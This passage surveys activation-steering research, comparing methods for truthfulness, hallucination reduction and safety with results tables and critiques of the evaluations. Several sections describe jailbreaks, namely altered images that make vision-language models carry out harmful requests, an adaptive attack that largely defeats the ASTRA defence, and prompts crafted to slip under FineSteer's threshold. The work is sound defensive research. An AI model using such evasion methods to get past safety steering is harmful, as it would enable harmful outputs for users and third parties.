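GrAInS lost most of its gain when it steered only one prompt token, while Bao and colleagues got better results from steering four tokens than from steering all of them. The difference in the number of tokens probably isn't the main reason these results differ, because steering only the last two prompt tokens of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.11 in Bao and colleagues' search for the best positions, compared with 0.93 for steering every token.

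A more likely reason is that GrAInS extracts its vector by subtracting activations, while Bao and colleagues train theirs. Subtraction doesn't test whether a change made in only one place will affect later tokens. Bao and colleagues steer only the four tokens during training, but their loss measures the probability of the whole response, so training can find a vector whose effect attention will carry to later tokens.

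For the same concepts, the cosine similarity between a vector trained to steer only the prompt and one trained to steer every token was below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that a vector made for every token, including a difference of means, can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens instead. They also found, for one concept in Gemma-2-2B, that steering every token greatly weakened the attention among the words of the user's instruction, while prompt-only steering left most of the attention pattern intact. This is a single example, but it fits the arithmetic results.

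The tasks are also scored differently. SPA-VL compares summed log-probabilities, so a push at every response token can add directly to the score. AxBench rates how well a response expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the instruction. A few mentions of the concept may be enough for the first rating, and pushing further lowers the other two.

In the search over positions, the best choice depended on the score used. Steering the entire prompt of Qwen2.5-32B gave a higher concept rating than steering four tokens (up to 1.58, compared with 1.33) but a lower overall score (0.88, compared with 1.16). Steering more tokens would therefore have looked better on a test that measured only the steered behaviour, as both tests in the GrAInS comparison do.

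Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding the GrAInS vector to four prompt tokens with a newly tuned λ, and by training a prompt-only vector on the same 50 preference pairs. For now, an operator with an extracted vector should steer every token, or at least every response token, as CAA does. An operator who trains a vector should try steering a few prompt tokens first, especially if the model is large and the prompts are short.

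### Steering hardest where the image matters

Both of these approaches fix the positions in advance. Token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), from *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead sets a new λ for each token that a vision-language model writes. It aims to reduce hallucination and is based on the observation that most words in a description hardly depend on the picture.

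To measure this, they let the model describe an image, then calculate the probability of each token in that description with and without the image:

gap = log P(token | image, prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the description is "A dog sleeps on a red sofa". The model might give "red" a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.03 without it, a gap of 3.0 in log probability. For "on", the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.88, a gap of 0.02. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most tokens had gaps near zero, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total gap.

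Many earlier methods for images average the change in activations over the whole response. Zhang and colleagues argue that this dilutes the signal. If only a fraction q of the tokens carry a consistent shift v, the average over all tokens is qv. Scaling that average back up to the length of v also amplifies the noise.

For example, suppose the image shifts the activations of only five tokens in a 100-token response, each by 10, and every activation also has random noise of about 10. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives a signal of 0.5 and noise of about 1, so the signal is half as large as the noise. Averaging over only the five gives a signal of 10 and noise of about 4.5, so the signal is more than twice as large as the noise.

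The argument is sound for a single response, but a steering vector is averaged over many. Using more examples reduces the noise, and the diluted average still points in the right direction, so a larger λ can restore its length. Dilution should therefore matter most when examples are scarce, or when the supposedly irrelevant tokens shift in a common direction of their own.

For each response, TLVS takes the average activation at the tokens with the largest gaps and subtracts the average at those with the smallest, ignoring whether the image raised or lowered a token's probability. Its steering vector is the first principal component of these differences across examples. An optional training stage adjusts the vector using responses in which people have corrected the hallucinations, with penalties for moving too far from the original vector or from the unsteered model's predictions.

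While the model writes, TLVS runs it twice at each step, with and without the image, and measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. It turns this difference into a number g between 0 and 1:

λ for this token = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) · g

If the strength λ ranges from 1 to 5, a token with g = 0.1 gets 1.4 and a token with g = 0.9 gets 4.6. TLVS also smooths λ from one token to the next and caps it according to the model's confidence.

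Zhang and colleagues found that when LLaVA and Qwen captioned photographs, TLVS steered the names of hallucinated objects more strongly on average than the names of real ones, and both more strongly than other words. The signal could have missed hallucinations, because a model often hallucinates when it relies on what usually appears in similar scenes and neglects the picture. Its predictions with and without the image would then be similar, and TLVS would steer too weakly. The results suggest that the signal works in most cases, although some hallucinations remained.

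An ablation on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, separates the effects of the method's parts. The table shows the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination and the percentage of objects in the image that the responses mention.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B: hallucinated | LLaVA-1.5-7B: objects mentioned | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: hallucinated | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
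| No steering | 36.4 | 50.3 | 29.0 | **51.6** |
| Extracted vector, fixed λ | 35.9 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed λ | 28.1 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Trained vector, λ set for each token | **19.7** | **51.8** | **16.7** | 51.2 |

With a fixed λ, the models also mentioned fewer real objects, so part of the reduction in hallucination may come from saying less. Setting λ for each token brought back mentions of real objects and reduced hallucination further. This is the best evidence in this section for varying the steering strength within a response.

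The evidence for choosing tokens when building the vector is much weaker. The extracted vector alone reduced hallucination by only 0.5 points in LLaVA and 2.2 in Qwen. The ablation also doesn't include a vector built from all the tokens, so it doesn't directly test the argument about dilution.

The benefit also varies by test. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, the full method raised LLaVA's average score from 85.09 to 89.78 but Qwen's only from 86.90 to 87.33. A yes-or-no answer has so few tokens that distributing the steering among them can't help much.

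### Intervening when the model is uncertain

Comparing runs with and without an image doesn't work for a text-only model, so choosing which tokens to steer requires another signal. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such signals in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, though they changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens instead of steering activations. They trained a second model to predict how good the finished response will be and based these changes on its predictions.

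They tried intervening at random steps, at the start of the response, at steps where attention reached far back in the text, and at steps where the model was uncertain. Choosing steps by uncertainty worked most reliably. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when one token is nearly certain. Intervening at 20% to 80% of the tokens gave the best balance between quality and computation, and intervening more often sometimes made the responses worse.

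If this carries over to steering vectors, using entropy to set λ would take little extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. It would miss confident mistakes, which are common in tests such as TruthfulQA. Hu and colleagues also found that intervening only at the start of a response was partly effective at best. This does not necessarily conflict with prompt-only steering, because changing the probabilities of early tokens, unlike steering the prompt, leaves the prompt's stored activations unchanged.

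### A hundred numbers instead of whole activations

An operator can also limit steering by changing fewer of the numbers in each activation. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that adding a full vector shifts useful, irrelevant and harmful features all at once. Their method, AUSteer, changes at most 100 of these numbers across the whole model, whereas CAA changes 4,096 at each steered token of Llama 2 7B.

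To choose the numbers, AUSteer runs the model on contrast pairs and counts how often each number is higher for the good example than for the bad one. A number that is higher in 90% of the pairs scores 0.9, and so does one that is lower in 90% of them. Counting avoids favouring later layers, where activations are larger. AUSteer then multiplies each chosen number x instead of adding a fixed amount:

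x' = x(1 + λr)

Here r is the share of pairs in which the number was higher for the good example. If the number was usually lower for the good example, the plus sign becomes a minus and r is the share of pairs in which it was lower.

Multiplication can move negative numbers in the wrong direction. Suppose a number is typically −0.2 in good examples and −0.6 in bad ones, so that r is close to 1. With λ = 1, steering doubles −0.2 to −0.4, which is closer to the bad examples. This may be rare in practice, because replacing the multiplication with a fixed addition lowered average accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 83.96% to 82.05%.

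The next table shows average accuracy in percent on three commonsense and two maths tests. AUSteer has one version for attention heads and one for feed-forward networks. SADI, an earlier method, scales the outputs of whole attention heads.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
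| CAA | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| SADI | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer, attention heads | 59.64 | 82.83 | **83.21** |
| AUSteer, feed-forward | **61.34** | **83.96** | 81.50 |

AUSteer's better version led SADI by 1.9 to 2.4 points, but which version was better depended on the model, so a user would have to try both. Choosing the numbers well matters. Randomly chosen numbers gave 79.08% accuracy on Gemma-2-9B, less than a point above the unsteered model. Ranking the numbers by the size of the difference between good and bad examples, as SADI does, gave 83.12%, and AUSteer's new way of counting added less than a point to that.

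Feng and colleagues also report that changing a single number in one attention head of Llama 2 raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 70.52% to 74.53%. Steering the whole head with SADI gave 73.70%. But they tried 32 numbers in that head, and the best of 32 results usually overstates the real gain. The main results are stronger evidence, and they agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding that refusal vectors still work with most of their numbers set to zero.

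### Steering only some prompts

FineSteer, a method by Weng and colleagues, decides for each prompt whether to steer at all. For example, a request for help with arithmetic doesn't need a vector that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

FineSteer first collects activations from prompts that need steering, such as jailbreaks, and uses principal components to find the few directions along which they vary most. For a new prompt, it subtracts the average of those activations from the prompt's activation and calculates what fraction of the remainder's squared length lies along these directions. If the remainder is (4, 3) and the only direction used is the first axis, the fraction is 16/25, or 0.64. For a remainder of (3, 4), it is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, FineSteer would steer only the first prompt.

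FineSteer also adapts the vector. It sorts the differences between good and bad responses into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a candidate vector. A small trained network then mixes the candidates according to the prompt and adds a correction. The ablation on Qwen2.5-7B removed each part in turn. The scores are the percentages of truthful answers, of blocked attacks from a jailbreak method called ReNeLLM, and of correct answers on GSM8K:

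| Version | TruthfulQA | Attacks blocked | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.41 | 4 | **97** |
| Steers every prompt | **54.77** | **97** | 34 |
| Same vector for every steered prompt | 50.86 | 88 | 94 |
| Complete FineSteer | 54.28 | **97** | 95 |

Deciding when to steer restored 61 of the 63 points that GSM8K accuracy had lost (about 97%), while barely lowering the other scores. On Qwen2.5-32B, steering four prompt tokens instead of every token recovered about 79% of the loss, though that experiment used different vectors and tests.

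Arithmetic problems are easy to tell apart from jailbreaks. XSTest is harder because it contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 92.8% of them without steering, 90.6% with FineSteer and 8.4% with a BiPO vector added to every prompt. BiPO blocked 99.0% of attacks and FineSteer blocked 98.1%.

Truthfulness may be a harder case because a question that invites a common myth can look much like any other question. Weng and colleagues measured the side effects only for jailbreak defence. They warn that an attacker could write a harmful prompt that falls below the threshold. Prompt-only and token-by-token steering don't have this weakness because they never skip a prompt.

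### Whether the extra control is worth it

Prompt-only steering takes about 1/37 of the computation needed to add a vector at every token, but the saving is small in practice because adding a vector takes little computation anyway. Its main advantage is that nobody has to choose λ for each concept. However, the training process is sensitive and only worth the effort for someone who wants many vectors for the same model.

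AUSteer saves little time, because changing either 100 or 4,096 numbers takes very little time compared with running the model. Users must choose how many numbers to steer as well as λ, and the best values differ between tasks. The gain is about two points, so AUSteer seems worthwhile only if users have enough held-out examples to tune both.

FineSteer took 113 seconds to train on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 8,951 seconds for BiPO. It generated text about as fast as AlphaSteer, at 40.43 milliseconds per token compared with 40.38. It needs examples of the prompts to steer, and the versions in these tests also learned from ordinary prompts. When both methods used 2,000 ordinary prompts, the model complied with 89.9% of the XSTest requests under FineSteer and 60.0% under AlphaSteer. For a model that receives all kinds of requests, deciding which prompts to steer is probably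 the first refinement to try. Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer only on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

TLVS runs the model with and without the image, which doubled the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds but needed only about 1% more memory. Fine-tuning with DPO on human corrections adds no time per token. On AMBER, it reduced the share of responses with hallucinations to 27.3% for LLaVA and 21.9% for Qwen, more than half of the improvement from TLVS.

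## Steering models that read images

An operator can steer a vision-language model in more places than a text model. The image encoder has its own activations, and the visual tokens pass through the language model alongside the words. Text methods such as CAA still work, because the operator can steer the language model and leave the encoder alone. But images lead to new mistakes, such as describing a fork that isn't on the table, and several groups have designed steering methods to reduce these mistakes. Many of these methods damage an image and measure how the activations change.

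### Separate vectors for the encoder and the language model

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) presented visual and textual intervention (VTI) in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. VTI adds one set of vectors to the vision encoder and another to the language model. They started from the observation that slightly corrupting an image changed about 15% of the encoder's output a lot but hardly changed the rest. Averaging the output over many corrupted copies made the model hallucinate less, although a single corrupted copy made it hallucinate more. They concluded that unstable visual features cause some hallucinations.

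Averaging activations over many partly hidden copies of every image would be slow and lose detail, so VTI imitates the effect with fixed vectors. For each of 50 images, it hides random patches in 50 different ways, averages the encoder's activations over the copies and subtracts the activations for the intact image. The first principal component of these differences is the visual vector. Each layer and each image position has its own vector, so VTI shifts the top left patch's activations the same way in every image.

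The textual vector comes from 50 pairs of captions. Each pair has a correct caption and one with hallucinations added using GPT-3.5. VTI subtracts the last token's activation for the hallucinated caption from that for the correct one, and again takes the first principal component of the differences. This half of VTI is similar to ICV, an earlier method from the same researchers.

Liu and colleagues tested VTI on captions for 500 photographs. Without steering, 51.0% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photo. The visual vectors alone reduced this to 43.2%, the textual vectors alone to 41.0%, and both together to 35.8%, so the two kinds of vector seem to correct partly different mistakes. The captions became about 8% shorter but mentioned slightly more of the real objects, so their shorter length doesn't fully explain the improvement.

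The visual vector's effect on hallucination is more certain than the explanation for it. Liu and colleagues describe hiding "a few patches", but give a mask ratio of 0.99. If that is the share of patches hidden, only about six of the 576 patches in a LLaVA-1.5 image stay visible in each copy. The average would then represent a nearly blank picture rather than a slightly noisy one, and the vector might reduce hallucination for some reason other than stability.

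Later work found that VTI has side effects. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that VTI changes how likely the token that ends a response is relative to other tokens, which can alter the length of a caption. In *Revis* (2026), VTI reduced the share of captions with hallucinations from 14.0% to 9.0%, but the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, fell from 70.18 to 56.38.

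### Blurring the whole picture or one object

*ICT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the encoder unchanged and steers selected attention heads in the language model, as Inference-Time Intervention does. It starts with 1,500 POPE questions that ask whether an object is in an image, all with the answer yes. For each question, it gives the model the object's name with the clear image, then with a noisy copy, and records every head's output at the last token. The average difference between the two outputs is the image-level vector.

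The object-level vector comes from the same procedure, except that the noise covers only the object, which is located by an object detector, Grounding DINO. ICT then trains a classifier for each head to tell clear images from noisy ones, and steers the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. ICT needs the detector only to build the vector, so steering adds almost no time to each response.

Chen and colleagues report that ICT raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on POPE by 7.09 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.44 for Qwen-VL. The gains in the nine individual results they list average slightly less, at 6.6 and 5.2 points. One of those nine results is for the set of questions used to compute the vector.

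In the same results, the detector added little. The image-level vector, which doesn't need a detector, raised the score by 5.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.1 for Qwen-VL when used alone. Adding the object-level vector gained another 0.8 points in one model and 0.1 in the other. A user could leave the detector out and keep most of the benefit, which weakens Nguyen and colleagues' criticism that ICT depends on one.

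### Finding the patches linked to harmful output

Attackers can alter an image so that a model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) presents ASTRA, a defence that tries to find the parts of such images that cause the harm and steer the model away from what they represent.

ASTRA starts with 16 altered images. For each one, it hides a random set of visual tokens, measures the log-probability that the model starts to comply, and repeats this 96 times with different sets. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-probability from which tokens were visible. A token gets a weight of about 3 if hiding it tends to lower the log-probability by 3. Because 96 measurements may be too few to estimate a weight for every token in an image, ASTRA uses Lasso, a kind of regression that assumes most weights are zero.

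ASTRA hides the 15 tokens with the largest weights and subtracts the resulting activation from the full image's activation. It averages these differences over the 16 images to get the steering vector. ASTRA needs only 1,536 test runs for the whole vector because it hides many tokens at once, although Nguyen and colleagues reject such attribution by direct testing as too computationally demanding for images.

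While the model writes, ASTRA subtracts the vector from each new token's activation, by an amount that depends on the activation:

h' = h − λ · max(0, cos(h − h₀, v)) · |h| · v / |v|

Here h₀ is the average activation over many ordinary inputs, and cos is the cosine similarity. Subtracting h₀ matters because activations tend to lie in a cluster far from zero, so all of them can point in roughly the same direction. Suppose h₀ is (8, 6) and v is (1, 0). If ASTRA didn't subtract h₀, it would steer a harmless activation of (5, 10), whose cosine similarity with v is 0.45. Subtracting h₀ gives (−3, 4), whose cosine similarity with v is −0.6, so ASTRA doesn't steer the activation.

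The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged over four attack strengths. The first column of numbers is the percentage of harmful requests that the model carried out, and the second is the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of its text in a separate test.

| Steering vector | Harmful requests carried out | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 52.8 |
| Random direction | 69.3 | 53.5 |
| Refusal vector from text, built as in CAA | 33.9 | 45.1 |
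| Whole altered image minus an empty image | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| Selected tokens, without subtracting h₀ | 49.8 | 31.7 |
| Selected tokens (full ASTRA) | **11.2** | **5.9** |

Choosing the tokens made a large difference here. The steering formula divides v by its length, so a longer vector doesn't have a stronger effect. Differences in length complicate many of the comparisons on text. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test a vector made by hiding 15 random tokens. The whole-image vector includes everything in the picture, such as the animal or object it shows, and hiding any small set of tokens instead might leave much of that out of the vector.

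The defence is much weaker if the attacker knows about it. When Wang and colleagues designed new altered images to defeat ASTRA, Qwen2-VL carried out 61.6% of the harmful requests on average, not far below the 71.5% it carried out without the defence. ASTRA worked better on MiniGPT-4, which carried out 18.6% with the defence and 48.6% without it.

### Training a small module or a single vector

Some researchers think that a fixed vector is poorly suited to images because the right behaviour depends on the input. *Learning to Steer* gives the example of safety, where a model should refuse a request for help with a crime but may need to answer a medical question by suggesting a doctor. Its method prompts the model to behave in a way suited to each training example, records how the activations change, and trains a small module to predict that change for new inputs.

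*SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a module. The module learns from pairs of prompts requesting a behaviour and its opposite. It then sets how much to change each number in an activation and how strongly to steer each layer, so nobody has to choose a layer by hand. It has 0.14% as many parameters as the model it steers, or about 10 million for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 100 times as many as one vector per layer would need in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper reports that the module beats earlier steering methods at following instructions and reducing hallucination.

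In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) train a steering vector on only one example. To choose it, they ask the model many questions several times each and pick the question whose answers vary most in quality, since an example that the model always gets right or always gets wrong is less useful for training. They then train the vector to raise the probability of a good response and lower that of a bad one, both written by the model itself.

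Training on one example could easily produce a bad vector, so the loss also keeps the vector close to an "anchor". The model describes the image, an image generator draws that description, and the anchor is the original image's features minus the drawing's. If the model described a dog that isn't in the image, the drawing will contain one, and the difference should point away from dogs. The finished vector is added only to the image tokens, at one layer.

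A preliminary experiment shows why the choice of example matters. LLaVA-style captioning errors appeared in 53.0% of captions without steering, 47.8% when every image had its own vector, and 51.4% ± 3.1 with one vector from a single random image. The single vector's average improvement of 1.6 points is only about half the spread, so an unlucky choice of image could easily make hallucination worse. Shi and colleagues report that their full method, with its selected example and anchor, consistently improves results.

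### GrAInS on three models

For prompts with images, GrAInS selects 20 helpful and 20 harmful tokens, which can be words, visual tokens or a mixture. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with VTI, ICT, CAA and LoRA, measuring the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (lower is better) and the share of preferred responses on SPA-VL (higher is better). All figures are percentages.

| Method | MMHal-Bench: LLaVA-1.6-7B | MMHal-Bench: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMHal-Bench: Gemma-3-12B | SPA-VL: LLaVA-1.6-7B | SPA-VL: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SPA-VL: Gemma-3-12B |
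|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.4 | 52.3 | 46.8 | 40.24 | 53.21 | 49.32 |
| LoRA | 56.5 | **46.1** | 46.4 | 45.72 | 56.83 | 52.37 |
| VTI | 58.7 | 49.9 | 46.0 | 42.46 | 54.42 | 51.45 |
| ICT | 59.2 | 51.5 | 45.7 | 43.18 | 54.45 | 52.13 |
| CAA | 61.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 43.71 | 53.60 | 50.63 |
| GrAInS | **51.4** | 47.3 | **44.2** | **48.35** | **58.90** | **53.51** |

GrAInS did best in five of the six columns. The exception is MMHal-Bench with Qwen, where both LoRA and SHARP, a steering method from 2025 that isn't in the table, had lower hallucination rates.

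MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, too few to support most of these rankings. At that size, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. GrAInS's 11-point improvement on LLaVA amounts to about 11 answers, while its improvement on Gemma amounts to two or three, and its lead over ICT on Gemma to one or two. CAA appears to make Qwen and Gemma hallucinate more, but only by one to three answers.

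VTI also did much worse here than in its original paper, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on the same test from 62% to 51%. GrAInS improved LLaVA-1.6 by almost exactly the same amount. The newer model may respond less to VTI, or VTI's settings may have been poorly suited to it. Either way, the published results don't establish that GrAInS reduces hallucination more than VTI can.

### Whether the examples overlap with the test

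MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so it matters where the 50 examples used to build each vector came from. Nguyen and colleagues write that they selected 50 samples from each dataset and evaluated directly on the MMHal-Bench test set. If this is literally true, they also used more than half of the test questions to build the vector.

However, GrAInS also reports following VTI's protocol, and VTI's 50 examples are captioned training images rather than MMHal-Bench questions. If GrAInS used those images, they probably didn't overlap with the test questions. The scores don't show whether there was overlap, because GrAInS's three hallucination rates don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of either 96 questions or the 46 that would remain after removing 50. The rates may be averages over several runs.

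An overlap would cast more doubt on the gain over the unsteered model than on the lead over VTI, ICT and CAA, because all the steering methods used the same 50 examples. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing λ on this test. Publishing the list of examples and how they chose λ would resolve both uncertainties.

### What SPA-VL measures

SPA-VL is much larger, but its main score only compares the log-probabilities of two given responses. This gives GrAInS an advantage, because it chooses its tokens by attributing the difference between these same two log-probabilities. VTI and ICT were designed to reduce hallucination and don't have this advantage.

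Even on this measure, steered LLaVA ranks the better response higher in only 48.35% of pairs. That is a real improvement on 40.24%, but it is still below the 50% expected by chance. The low score may be due to the metric as much as the model, because comparing summed log-probabilities tends to favour shorter responses.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored generated answers on SPA-VL by BLEU accuracy, which depends on overlap in wording:

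| Method | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.38 | 49.17 |
| LoRA | 47.27 | 51.74 |
| VTI | 45.92 | 51.87 |
| ICT | **47.65** | 52.01 |
| CAA | 42.13 | 50.14 |
| GrAInS | 46.79 | **53.02** |

Measured by overlap in wording, GrAInS does about as well as ICT. On LLaVA, ICT and LoRA both beat GrAInS, whose gain over the unsteered model is 4.4 points instead of 8.1. On Qwen, GrAInS still leads, but its margin over ICT is 1.0 point instead of 4.5. Overlap in wording is a crude measure of safety, since a refusal can share many words with a harmful answer, but it does measure what the model writes.

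### A model with 72 billion parameters

Nguyen and colleagues also tested GrAInS on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the largest models in this literature. On 500 SPA-VL items, the model preferred the better response 73.6% of the time without steering, 74.0% with CAA and 76.2% with GrAInS.

These differences are small in absolute terms. GrAInS got 13 more items right than the unsteered model and 11 more than CAA. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 or 2.0 points. The difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points if they came from separate samples.

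The methods were tested on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the 2.6-point gain would be about 1.4 points if steering changed the result on 10% of the items, and about 1.0 if it changed 5%. The gain is therefore probably real, but we can't tell from this test whether it is closer to 1 point or 5. The measured gain is also less than half the 5.7 points that GrAInS gained on the 7-billion-parameter version, though the larger model had less room to improve.

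### Whether the vector has to come from the image

Nguyen and colleagues checked how many of the tokens that GrAInS selected on SPA-VL were visual:

| Share of selected tokens that were visual | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 31.42% |
| 20% to 80% | 42.43% |
| More than 80% | 26.15% |

Words are selected far more often than chance would predict. If a prompt has 256 visual tokens and a 20-token question, the image makes up about 93% of it, so random selection would put nearly every such prompt in the last row. A single word of the question evidently tends to influence the response more than a single piece of the picture, which makes sense because neighbouring pieces often show the same thing.

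They then restricted GrAInS to one kind of token. The scores are again the percentage of SPA-VL pairs in which the model preferred the better response:

| Tokens GrAInS could select | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 40.24 | 53.21 | 46.73 |
| Only words | 44.30 | 56.42 | 50.36 |
| Only visual tokens | 46.47 | 56.29 | 51.38 |
| Both | **48.35** | **58.90** | **53.63** |

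GrAInS worked best when it selected from both visual tokens and words, but selecting only visual tokens gave 67% of the average gain and selecting only words gave 53%. The test may slightly understate the effect of words, because a short question might not contain 40 tokens to select. Even so, the words-only version scored higher on both models than VTI and ICT, which were designed for images. The image was still in the prompt, so the activations could reflect it, but the words-only version didn't need to identify which parts of the image mattered.

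Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built steering vectors without using images. A vision-language model usually contains a language model that was first trained on text alone. They computed vectors from that text-only model, using a difference of means, probes or sparse autoencoders, and added them to the full model while it answered questions about pictures. On CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, the difference of means improved accuracy by up to 7.3% on questions about where objects are and by up to 3.3% on counting, and it beat prompting. In the 2026 version of the paper, the gain reaches 34.2% on counting in CLEVR, another dataset. These are best cases, not averages, but they suggest that a direction for an idea such as "to the left of" can work whether the idea comes from a sentence or a picture.

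Text vectors were much less useful against altered images. In the ASTRA experiments, Qwen2-VL still carried out 69.1% of harmful requests when steered with a vector built from written jailbreaks, hardly fewer than with no defence. The refusal vector lowered this rate more, even more than the vector built from whole images, but it barely reduced toxicity. For a skill or behaviour that people can describe in words, a text vector is a sensible first try because it requires no images. For a problem that exists only in the pixels, the vector probably has to come from images, and ASTRA's results suggest building it from the visual tokens that matter instead of the whole picture.

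## What steering costs in fluency and general ability

Most of the results so far measure only the behaviour researchers wanted to change. A vector that made a model more truthful but worse at law and chemistry would score well on those tests. Nguyen and colleagues say that GrAInS achieves its gains "without degrading fluency or general capabilities". They tested the steered models on MMLU and MMMU, with five solved examples before each question. The table shows accuracy in percent. RUDDER, like SHARP, is a 2025 method for reducing hallucination.

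| Method | MMLU: Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU: Qwen2.5-7B | MMMU: LLaVA-1.6-7B | MMMU: Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.27 | 74.58 | 35.81 | 58.64 |
| LoRA | 67.69 | 72.17 | 34.55 | 57.36 |
| ICV | **69.18** | **74.41** | – | – |
| NL-ITI | 65.74 | 70.33 | – | – |
| VTI | – | – | **35.63** | **58.41** |
| ICT | – | – | 34.11 | 53.29 |
| RUDDER | – | – | 33.75 | 52.63 |
| SHARP | – | – | 31.68 | 49.82 |
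| CAA | 51.49 | 62.91 | 33.29 | 41.51 |
| GrAInS | 69.15 | 74.29 | 34.92 | 58.13 |

CAA lowered Llama's MMLU score by 17.78 points, while GrAInS lowered it by 0.12. Guessing would score 25%, so CAA removed about 40% of Llama's margin over guessing. On MMMU, CAA lowered Qwen's score by 17.13 points. It lowered LLaVA's by only 2.52, but LLaVA started about ten points above guessing and had less room to fall.

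ICV and VTI, which don't use attribution, also preserve ability. With Llama, ICV scored 0.03 points higher than GrAInS on MMLU, a difference of about four questions if the researchers used the full test set of 14,000. VTI scored slightly higher than GrAInS on MMMU with both models.

### Whether rescaling protects the model

Nguyen and colleagues credit the preserved scores to "selective, attribution-guided interventions". But ICV and GrAInS also have norm rescaling in common, and another of their ablations removed it:

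| Version | MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.58 | 58.64 |
| GrAInS | 74.29 | 58.13 |
| GrAInS without rescaling | 70.65 | 49.96 |

Without rescaling, GrAInS lost another 3.64 points on MMLU and 8.17 on MMMU. Although it still chose its tokens by attribution, it did about as badly as NL-ITI on MMLU and SHARP on MMMU. Rescaling prevented about 93% of the loss on both benchmarks.

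The ablation may exaggerate this, because Nguyen and colleagues don't mention choosing a new λ after removing the rescaling, and a smaller one might have done less harm. ICV also changed the models' behaviour less than GrAInS did, raising Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy by 1.7 points compared with 8.4, and that alone could explain why it did little harm. But NL-ITI had an even smaller effect on truthfulness and still lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 4.3 points, so a small effect isn't enough to protect a model. Most likely, rescaling protects general ability, and the way GrAInS builds its vector explains why it gains more truthfulness than ICV for the same small loss of ability.

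### Direction and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and steered one layer three quarters of the way through each model.

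They first checked whether the information about these concepts lies in an activation's direction or its length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe told truthful from untruthful answers with 81.6% accuracy. When they scaled every activation to length 1, accuracy was 81.1%. A probe that had only the length got 53.8%, close to guessing. The other models and concepts showed the same pattern, so almost all the information about a concept is in the activation's direction rather than its length.

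This seems to favour rescaling, since length could then stay fixed at no cost. Their steering experiments gave a more complicated answer. They turned each token's activation until its cosine similarity with the steering vector reached a target, and varied only the length. Suppose an activation has length 10, lies at a right angle to the steering vector, and has to reach a cosine of 0.7:

| Method | Part along the steering vector | Everything else | Length |
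|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding the vector | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |
| Rotating, with the original length | 7 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotating, then lengthening by 20% | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |

The three steered activations point in the same direction, and at low targets their length made little difference. At a target of 0.7, keeping the original length raised perplexity sharply and lowered MMLU scores, while plain addition did much less damage. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 points.

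Macocco and colleagues found that perplexity doesn't distinguish fluent generated text from repetition. This problem doesn't affect Aparin and Gaintseva's results, because they measured how well the steered model itself predicts ordinary Wikipedia passages, and a model can't improve that score by generating repetitive text.

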